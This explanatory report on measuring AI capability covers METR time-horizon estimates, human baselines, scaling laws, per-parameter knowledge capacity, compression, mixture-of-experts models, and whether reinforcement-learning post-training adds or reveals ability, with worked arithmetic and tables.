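Human working time, the basis of METR's time horizons, is another popular measure. A horizon that grows from 3 minutes to 30 looks like the same progress as one that grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the first increase is much easier for AI.

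They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. METR's usual calculation uses a logistic curve like the one applied to OpenAI's research tasks above, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that assumption with a flexible curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance that a model completes a task that takes people t minutes, α is the model's ability, and β measures how strongly difficulty affects success. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR assumes f is a straight line, but the curve that fits the data best is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a 20-minute task is only a little harder for AI models than a 3-minute one.

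A model's 50% horizon is the time t at which f(log₂ t) equals α/β, so a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot where f is flat. Suppose each doubling of human time adds 0.2 units of difficulty in the flat stretch and 1 unit above it. A tenfold increase in time is about 3.3 doublings, so going from 3 to 30 minutes requires 0.66 units of extra ability, and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires 3.3 units, five times as much. The 0.2 is invented for illustration, but the direction matches what they found.

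Nguyen and Fithian compared their new curve with the old one on groups of tasks they had left out of the fitting. On average, theirs predicted the results better on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. The two curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the study changes estimates of past progress more than the latest horizons.

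Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's ability score α on a suitable scale, without converting it into human time, and the result almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability in software work, with the minute labels in the middle of its scale slightly misplaced.

A 50% horizon of one hour is also easy to misread, because a model with that horizon probably succeeds reliably on some one-hour tasks and fails reliably on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's data include repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. If every attempt were independent, the usual curve predicts that about 60% of these sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%.

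The human times are also flawed. METR averages only the attempts in which the person succeeded, and it uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks where it had no valid measurement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes METR's warning that counting only successes makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four people would need 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, and the slowest gives up. The geometric mean, which METR uses, is 2 hours for the three who finish and 2.8 hours for all four. Leaving out failed attempts in this way makes a model's horizon look too short.

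The horizons this method gives depend on the type of task and the choice of human baseline. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and found it useful for ranking models, but for this reason it treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark. A four-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has half the ability of someone who works an eight-hour day.

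### What human comparisons are good for

Human comparisons are still useful. Nguyen and Fithian find that human time predicts difficulty for AI well across METR's software tasks as a whole, and they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. An employer can also understand an hour of a programmer's work without training in statistics. The alternative, an index such as the ECI, can combine many more benchmarks because it isn't tied to human time, but the employer can't tell from a five-point rise which jobs she could hand over.

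Outside software, the time a person needs for a task is a much poorer guide to whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time did little to predict whether AI would succeed on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR had a similar problem with questions about videos, because a video can take a person an hour to watch and the question about it can still be easy. Anyone who wants to use human time in a new field should first check that longer tasks are harder for AI there.

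The right human baseline depends on the decision it will inform. A company that wants to automate a job should compare the system with the people who do that job now, with their usual tools and the same standard of acceptable work. A safety evaluator who worries that a model could help amateurs make a weapon needs to know what amateurs can do without it, because a comparison with leading scientists could make a dangerous improvement look small.

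A person and a machine may also have equal scores, each misreading 5% of images, but the machine may make mistakes that nobody expects. Firestone mentions an image classifier that labelled an overturned school bus on a wintry road "snowplow". For a scientist who studies vision, it matters whether the program lacked the knowledge or merely failed to show it. A company deciding whether to put that program in a car needs to know how often it will make such mistakes on the road, and whether engineers can remove the cause before anyone drives the car.

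## Whether a model's parameters hold spare capacity

Engineers can delete some of a model's parameters, or store them all less precisely, and run the same tests again. Scores that hardly change are much better evidence that part of the model was idle than that the model could do more if someone put that part to work.

### Room for better training

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a model will perform from its size and the amount of training it gets. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models at DeepMind and fitted this formula to the results:

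L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. It is the average, over the text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text can't be predicted perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having a limited number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are constants found by fitting the formula to the data.

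Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They also trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, since e^−1.94 ≈ 0.14. The last two terms, which add up to about 0.25, are called the reducible loss because a larger model or longer training would lower them.

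The reducible loss describes what the finished model lacks, not capability it has but leaves unused. A developer can reduce the 0.083 only by building a model with more parameters, and the 0.163 only by training on more text. Prompts and scaffolds can't reduce either. The loss also doesn't show how much a better prompt would help, because a model with a loss of 1.94 might score 60% on a test with one prompt and 90% with another.

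In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI re-estimated the constants using data they reconstructed from a chart in the original paper. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding the constants for publication had made the fit worse. The table shows rounded results for a model of Chinchilla's size under both sets of constants.

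| | Published constants | Re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of an ideal predictor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Extra loss from limited training | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Fall in loss if parameters double | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Fall in loss if training tokens double | 0.029 | 0.017 |

The last two rows show why the correction matters to developers. Doubling the parameters or the tokens roughly doubles the computing needed for training, so a developer has divided a fixed budget well when either doubling would lower the loss by about the same amount. With the re-estimated constants, the two reductions are about equal at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the original constants would have implied a ratio of about 70.

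The two sets of constants give reducible losses of 0.25 and 0.16, so even by this measure researchers don't know precisely how much improvement is left. Both sets come from models with at most about 16 billion parameters, which makes any figure for a 70-billion-parameter model an extrapolation.

A percentage would be even less informative, because it depends on the baseline and doesn't measure the share of the model's ability that goes unused. With the published constants, the reducible loss is 13% of the total. But guessing at random from Chinchilla's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens would produce a loss of 10.37, the value that *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) also gives for this vocabulary. Relative to that baseline, the model has already eliminated 97% of the loss that any model could eliminate, leaving 3%.

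The strongest evidence for spare capacity comes from models that had too little training for their size. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter. Chinchilla, a later DeepMind model a quarter of the size, was trained on more data with the same computing budget and beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Under the scaling law published with Chinchilla, limited training data added 0.25 to Gopher's loss, while limited size added only 0.05. Gopher could probably have learned much more with longer training, but that would have changed its parameters and produced a different model. Users could not have gotten those additional abilities from the finished Gopher.

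Many newer models are trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,875. A ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model costs less to run, so a developer may prefer to train a small model for much longer. Such a model should have much less room for further learning than Gopher had.

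### How many facts fit in a parameter

The amount of information a model can store is a more direct measure of its capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can store, in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They invented biographies of people with random birth dates, birthplaces, universities, fields of study and employers, trained models on them, and calculated how much of this information the models had retained.

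Each biography contains about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store the details of roughly 4 million people. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the figure fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

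Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Choosing one of 2,048 tokens takes 11 bits, so a string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The model can't work out any token from the others, which means that whatever it predicts better than chance must come from memory. They defined the amount memorised as

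bits memorised = bits in the data − bits needed to write the data down with the model's help

As Morris and colleagues gave a model more strings, the amount it memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the equivalent of almost 36,000 strings. The researchers call their measurements a lower bound on capacity because training may not find the best way to store the data.

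The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits differ partly because they measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, although the model also had to learn the sentences around them and connect each fact to the right name. Morris and colleagues trained on text with no structure to learn and counted every token. They also repeated the data far more often. Their training presented about two billion strings in total, so each of 36,000 different strings appeared more than 50,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that more than 1,000 presentations would raise their figure much, so the extra repetition may explain little of the difference.

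*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes the 3.6 bits as a refinement of the 2 bits and combines them into a range of 2 to 4. This blurs the distinction between facts a model can answer questions about and strings it has only memorised. Allen-Zhu and Li checked that their models could answer questions about the facts after some fine-tuning. They also cite their earlier finding that a model trained on a single wording of each biography can store the text word for word in its parameters and still answer almost no questions about it.

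The tested models were very small. Allen-Zhu and Li's largest had half a billion parameters, and Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models of no more than 20 million. Chinchilla has 70 billion, which is 140 times the first figure and 3,500 times the second. Capacity per parameter may vary even among small models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar test on even smaller models, the smallest of which stored only about 4,900 bits, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. According to the paper, these measurements are not an upper limit for the architecture.

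### Why full storage is a poor measure of ability

If a model stores 3.6 bits of data in each 16-bit parameter, the other 78% of the memory isn't necessarily available for more data, because training may need the extra precision to adjust the parameters in small steps. When Morris and colleagues trained models with 32 bits per parameter instead of 16, storage rose by only 9%, from an average of 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added memory stored no extra data.

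A model also doesn't have to store what it can work out. Learning how to add takes much less storage than memorising a million sums, and it lets the model answer sums that never appeared in its training, which a model that had only memorised may get wrong. When Morris and colleagues switched from random strings to real text, their models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity. As the amount of text grew further, the models memorised less of each passage and learned more general patterns.

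Large models pass that point early in training. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3 8B could hold about 29 billion bits. It trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it has room for about 0.002 bits per token. It can't have memorised more than a tiny fraction of that text, and most of its ability to predict the rest must come from patterns that many passages share.

The quality of the training data also affects how much useful knowledge a model stores in its parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much junk text. With 100 presentations of each useful fact, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. When a special marker preceded every useful passage, as a website's name might, it fell only by a factor of 2. A finished model could therefore contain far fewer useful facts than its size allows, but filling that spare capacity takes better training data.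 The marker helped because it was there during training, so adding it to a prompt afterwards couldn't recover facts that the model had never stored.

### Storing parameters less precisely

Quantization means storing each parameter with fewer bits, which makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. An 8-bit parameter can take 256 values and a 4-bit parameter only 16. Allen-Zhu and Li found that reducing their trained models from 16 bits to 8 hardly affected how many facts they stored, even in models that already stored as many as they could. At 4 bits, the models stored 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter, down from about 2.

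In principle, 4 bits are enough to hold 2 bits of knowledge. The fall to 0.7 bits shows that some of the apparently spare bits were needed, at least with this compression method. Another method might preserve more of the knowledge.

How much precision a model can spare also depends on how much it has been trained. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that quantizing a model after training did more damage when the model had trained on more data. Its models had 30 to 220 million parameters and were trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) describes a similar result by Ouyang and colleagues, in which larger or undertrained models tolerated low precision better than fully trained ones. One plausible explanation is that longer training encodes more in small differences between parameters, which rounding then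 erases. If so, an undertrained model can spare precision partly because it has learned less.

*Scaling Laws for Precision* also studied models trained at low precision. According to *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025), it found that such a model behaves like a smaller model trained at high precision, so N in the Chinchilla formula is replaced with a smaller effective number of parameters. For example, if low precision made a model of 70 billion parameters behave like one of 50 billion, its loss would rise by about 0.01 under the published constants. That is a small increase if the model needs half the memory. The exact law may not hold for every number format, since later work by Sun and colleagues found that it fitted floating-point formats poorly.

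Developers of current models also trade accuracy for speed and lower memory use. On its *Mistral Small 4* page, Mistral AI recommends an 8-bit version of this 2026 model for the best accuracy. It also offers a 4-bit version that runs faster and needs less memory, but warns users to expect worse performance on long inputs. A company that tested the 4-bit version only on short questions might wrongly conclude that it performs as well as the 8-bit version.

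### Removing whole layers

Layer pruning is a cruder way to shrink a model. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts the output of the one before. Engineers can remove a block of layers and connect the rest. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) is about the later layers, and its title suggests that they contribute surprisingly little.

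Whether a layer seems useless depends on the test. In a hypothetical example, pruning lowers a model's chance of getting each step of a problem right from 99% to 97%. On one-step questions, the score falls by 2 points, which a tester could easily dismiss as noise. On problems with 30 steps that must all be right, it falls from 74% (0.99³⁰) to 40% (0.97³⁰). A pruned model could therefore do well on short factual questions and badly on long calculations.

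Allen-Zhu and Li trained some models without MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each token separately, but kept the attention parts, which combine information from different tokens. When training presented each fact 1,000 times, these models stored as much knowledge per parameter as models with MLPs. With 100 presentations, they stored less by a factor of more than 1.5. The MLPs seemed dispensable only when training was long enough for the rest of the model to make up for their absence. A part that engineers can remove in one experiment may therefore have been useful in another.

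### Models that use a few parameters at a time

Some models are designed to leave most of their parameters inactive for any given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large number of sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. This lets the model store what it learns in many parameters without running all of them every time.

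Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) page lists 1.05 trillion parameters for the company's newest large model, of which 52 billion, or just under 5%, are active for each token. Journal du Net's October launch report, *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, gave 49 billion active parameters, which would also be just under 5%. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model has 128 experts and uses four of them at each step, plus one shared expert that is always active.

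The other 95% of the parameters are idle only temporarily, because different tokens use different experts. If the router chose 4 of the 128 experts evenly and at random for each token, each expert would have a 1 in 32 chance of being used, and the chance that it went unused for 100 tokens in a row would be (31/32)¹⁰⁰, or about 4%. A paragraph of ordinary length would then use nearly every expert. Real routers don't choose at random, so some experts will be used much more often than others, but a rarely used expert may still be essential when its subject comes up. Counting activity at a single moment can miss such experts, just as it can miss the brain's silent neurons.

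Allen-Zhu and Li trained mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts, which used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token. If the inactive parameters had stored nothing, these models should have stored about 9% as many facts as ordinary models with the same total number of parameters. They stored about 77% as many (a reduction by a factor of 1.3), so most of their knowledge must have been in parameters that were inactive for any given token.

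Running all 128 experts on every token would probably not make Mistral Large 4 more capable. Training adapted the rest of the model to the output of a few chosen experts, so running the others too would add signals it was not trained to combine. A poor router could in theory hide an ability the model has by sending tokens to the wrong experts. To show this, someone would have to raise the model's score by changing the routing without changing any parameters.

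Developers choose the share of active parameters mostly on the basis of cost. Mistral AI's previous large model had 41 billion active parameters out of 675 billion, or about 6%, according to *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). The new model has a smaller active share but more active parameters, so it uses more computation per token. The lower percentage therefore doesn't show that the company has started to use its models less fully.

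### A smaller model with the same score

Redundancy in a model's parameters matters because it lets developers compress the model and cut the cost of hardware. At 16 bits per parameter, Mistral Large 4 would take up about 2,100 gigabytes. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that the 4-bit version takes up about 610 gigabytes and needs four data-centre processors. Other developers have compressed the model to 233 gigabytes, less than 2 bits per parameter, but nobody has published a measurement of what it loses. If Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter holds for a model this large, a file of that size has little or no spare capacity.

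Compression can even raise the best score within a fixed budget, because a cheaper model allows more attempts for the same money. The gain comes from the extra attempts, not from the parameters that were removed.

Compression combined with better elicitation could show whether the deleted parameters support ability that a standard test misses. Suppose a model scores 60% with the standard procedure and 90% with the best known one, and deleting a fifth of its parameters leaves the standard score at 60%. If the smaller model reaches only 75% with the best procedure, the deleted parameters were contributing to an ability that the standard test missed. If it still reaches 90%, they were probably redundant for those tasks. But testers can find the original model's 30 points of headroom by trying the better procedure on it, without deleting anything.

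## Whether training reveals ability or adds it

A base model's scores can rise several-fold during post-training, and people explain the rise in two ways. If training only makes the base model's rare good answers common, the low scores greatly understated the model's ability. If training creates solutions that the base model had no realistic chance of producing, the low scores were accurate. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method used to train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

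### How the training works

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several solutions to a problem, such as a competition math question. A verifier checks each final answer against the known one or, for code, runs tests, then gives the solution a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful solutions more likely and the failures less likely.

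GRPO, the most common algorithm in the studies below, scores each solution against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 1 solution in 8 is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct solution gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38, so training strongly favors the correct one. If all eight fail, their rewards are identical and there is no difference to learn from. That happens 66% of the time when the model has a 5% chance of success per attempt, and 99% of the time when it has a 0.1% chance.

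The model therefore learns mostly from problems it can already solve occasionally. This is a reason to expect training to reveal existing ability, though practice on those problems could also teach the model something that helps with harder ones.

### Where the base model overtakes the trained one

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared pass@k before and after training to test whether training adds solutions or only makes existing ones more frequent. If it only makes existing ones more frequent, the original model should catch up as both models get more attempts; otherwise, the trained model should keep its lead.

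The mathematics tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Other tests covered programming and questions about images, using starting models that already had some fine-tuning. In all three fields, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

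The table follows one 7-billion-parameter model through training. The scores are for test problems that it didn't train on.

| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model scored 59 points higher when a tester could make 256 attempts at each problem and check them against an answer key than when it had one attempt. Training turned about 18 of those points into one-attempt performance, but it lowered the 256-attempt score by 5 points.

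Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning, and their results mostly support that. But when they compared six training algorithms on the same test problems, three of the trained models solved slightly more problems than the base model within 256 attempts per problem, with the best solving 69.7%. These are practically ties, so the narrowing isn't inevitable. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

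By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 clearly outperformed its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. Such training brings in outside information, whereas in RLVR the model learns from its own attempts.

### How the curves cross

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance on each attempt at every problem in a set. Training raises the chance to 60% on four fifths of the problems but reduces it to zero on the rest. Then

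base model: pass@k = 1 − 0.95^k

trained model: pass@k = 0.8 × (1 − 0.4^k)

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 2 | 10% | 67% |
| 16 | 56% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 64 | 96% | 80% |

The curves cross between 31 and 32 attempts. The trained model is the better choice for someone who needs a right answer the first time, but someone who can check 64 answers would solve more problems with the base model.

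A crossing shows only that losses eventually outnumber gains, so the trained model may still have gained new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that during training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had missed in all 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve a larger number. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports nearly equal losses and gains under standard training, with the model losing 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and gaining 5.4%.

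According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the problems a model is most likely to stop solving after training are those the base model solves only rarely. This fits how GRPO works. The model seldom produces a correct solution to such a problem, so GRPO seldom reinforces one, and training on other problems can make it even less likely.

### Longer training and harder puzzles

The best-known evidence that training adds ability is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which Liu and colleagues published in 2025. They argue that base models catch up with RLVR-trained models only in fields that their earlier training covered well, and that RLVR can add a good deal elsewhere. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for a long time, used several methods to keep its answers varied, and highlighted its results on logic puzzles that the starting model did poorly on.

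In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) retested ProRL's models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Liu is a co-author, so this wasn't a test by opponents. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of questions with one attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model was ahead, by 40% to 30%.

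On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tried. Across all the benchmarks, its second version solved 48 questions on which the starting model had failed every time, but failed every time on 175 that the starting model had solved. ProRL therefore seems to have gained the ability to solve some new problems, but lost the ability to solve far more.

Part of ProRL's original advantage may have come from answer formatting. It had trained on puzzles from the same collection and had learned the expected answer format, while the starting model might write a palindrome with spaces between the letters and get no credit. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted more formats, so their scores aren't comparable with those Liu and colleagues reported.

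ProRL's starting model had also been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The comparison shows what reinforcement learning added to that model, so it is less informative about what pre-training alone supplied.

### Getting more from a base model without training

If a base model already contains good solutions, better sampling should bring them out. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) changed only how they drew answers from base models, without further training or an answer key.

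Their method favours solutions to which the model assigns a high probability as a whole. It raises the probability of each complete solution to a power, in their case 4, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model can give three solutions, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The fourth powers are 0.0256, 0.0081 and 0.0081, so after rescaling, the first solution's probability rises from 40% to 61%.

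A simpler method, low-temperature sampling, makes the same adjustment one token at a time, which can make the most likely solution less likely. If the two 30% solutions begin with the same word, that word has a 60% chance of coming first, and favouring likely first words lowers the chance of the 40% solution to about 16%.

Nobody can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate the result. The model writes a block of text, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. The program decides whether to keep the new version by comparing how probable the two versions are. The program repeats this process ten times before the model writes the next block.

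The table gives one-attempt scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The trained version had practised on problems from the same collection as MATH500.

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO training | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

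On MATH500, the new sampling method recovered 87% of the gain from training but used nearly nine times as many tokens. Low temperature alone, which requires no extra tokens, recovered 67%. Much of the apparent gain from training therefore came from comparing the trained model with a poorly sampled base model.

This is good evidence that the base model had large headroom in mathematics. The programming result is weaker evidence that sampling beats training, because the trained model had practised only on mathematics. In another of the paper's comparisons, training lowered a model's programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, which would be easy for sampling to beat.

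### What many attempts can prove

Under pass@k, a lucky guess counts as a success. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the correct answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Guessing also favours the base model, because its answers are more varied. Wu and colleagues found that training made final answers less varied in every comparison they ran.

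Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that the base model sometimes guessed without any reasoning, and the curves still crossed. They also read the successful solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 24 of the 25 hardest questions the base model solved had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The same trend appears in programming, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by luck.

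Judging the reasoning is difficult. One solution that Yue and colleagues print as correct is to a problem about residents who own rings, golf clubs and other items. The base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, giving the right answer, 73. The method is sound, so this isn't a pure guess, but a strict marker would reject the solution.

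A finite number of attempts also can't prove that a model lacks a solution. If a model fails n independent times, its success rate p could still be as high as the value for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

with 95% confidence. That is about 0.3% for 1,024 failures and 0.02% for 16,384. In fact no solution is strictly impossible, since a language model normally gives every token some probability, however small. "Could the base model have solved this?" is only a useful question with a limit on the number of attempts.

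Chance affects the counts of gained and lost problems too. A model that solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Two runs of the same model would give different results on about 46% of such problems, and a researcher might mistake those differences for effects of training. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't easily explain ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses.

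### More reliable steps, newly solvable problems

Several recent studies make the two sides look less opposed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the solution about once in 70,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail 1,024 times in a row. If training raises accuracy on each step to 95%, the model succeeds on 7.7% of attempts and will very probably solve the problem within 64 attempts.

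In this example, the model learned no new kind of step, so people who say that training only sharpens existing skills are right about that much. But training did add the ability to solve the problem in practice, because the base model's score of zero was accurate for anyone with a realistic budget.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested a similar idea with models whose entire training they controlled. They pre-trained small models on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses. Reinforcement learning on problems in this range improved one-attempt scores but not pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. When reinforcement learning used slightly longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations,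 pass@128 rose both at that length and at 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored almost nothing.

Zhang and colleagues think earlier studies disagreed because pre-training had covered some of their tasks much more than others. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers heavily, while studies that found new abilities often used unfamiliar synthetic tasks. The explanation is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues used models with only 100 million parameters and one family of problems.

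Training can teach a model to do tasks that it never solved before. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used programming tasks that the original model never fully solved. Rewarding only complete success taught it nothing, so the researchers first rewarded it for the share of tests that its code passed. After they switched to rewarding complete success, its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, but it eventually solved almost all of the tasks. The model must have had some relevant skill, or the first stage would have had nothing to reward, but saying that it could already do the tasks would overstate its ability.

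Researchers can still read similar results in opposite ways. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested 13 versions of an existing 1-billion-parameter model, saved during its training, on GSM8K. The share of problems it solved in one attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share it solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the second rise as proof that the knowledge was already there, but by Yue and colleagues' reasoning it would, if anything, suggest added ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has better evidence for existing knowledge. It identified 29 GSM8K problems that a model got right only after training, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Yet the same study found that much longer training could add modest improvements in reasoning, so the answer may depend on how long training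 lasts.

### Larger models and agents

These results come mostly from small open models, whose developers publish both the base model and the trained one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossing at 14 billion parameters, where training raised the one-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered the score within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. In Wu and colleagues' tests, two 14-billion-parameter models each stopped solving 23 questions after training, and they started solving 8 and 16 new ones, respectively. These changes are much smaller than ProRL's, but the larger models already solved nearly all of the mathematics questions, so they had little room to improve.

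Still larger base models also have rare successes. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter base model whose developers judged its reasoning over many attempts, because single attempts varied widely and often had formatting errors. They also found the method useful for a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model.

Agents may gain more from training because they can learn to search for information and use what they find. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents 64 attempts with up to five rounds of searching. On questions that compare two things, agents solved 5 problems after training that they hadn't solved before, and failed 1 that they had. Results on MATH-500, which wasn't part of the training, didn't change.

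*KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its starting model, GLM 4.5 Air, did with sixteen, and treats this as evidence of new ability. But the trained model in the worked example above also does better with two attempts (67%) than its base model does with sixteen (56%), and the base model still overtakes it at 32 attempts. KARL's result would be stronger evidence if the starting model had been given hundreds of attempts.

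Companies rarely let outsiders sample the base models of closed frontier systems, so outsiders usually can't draw the same curves for them. The basic mechanism probably still applies, since these systems also have to succeed sometimes before they can learn from success. But the numbers may differ, because frontier developers can train for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and the evidence for added ability is strongest for that kind of training.

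### Counting what the change cost

Asking how much data and computing the training took is more useful than asking whether the base model could ever have found a solution. If it took a tiny fraction of what is needed to teach the same skill to a model that lacks it, most of the ability was already there. If it took about as much, training added the ability. Researchers use the same reasoning when a little fine-tuning recovers an ability they had deliberately hidden.

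Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a way to measure the data side. They define the information that a model contains about a task as

I = C(task) − C(task | model)

C(task) is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task by itself, and C(task | model) is the length of the shortest program that reaches it with access to the model's parameters. Any examples, prompts or changes to the parameters count towards the length. If the shortest program is a gigabyte without the model and a megabyte with it, the model supplied 99.9% of the information.

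Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough to get strong performance. Models that had only been pre-trained could also perform well, but they typically needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same scores. Pre-training had made the performance possible, but a prompt of a few kilobytes might not have been enough to bring it out.

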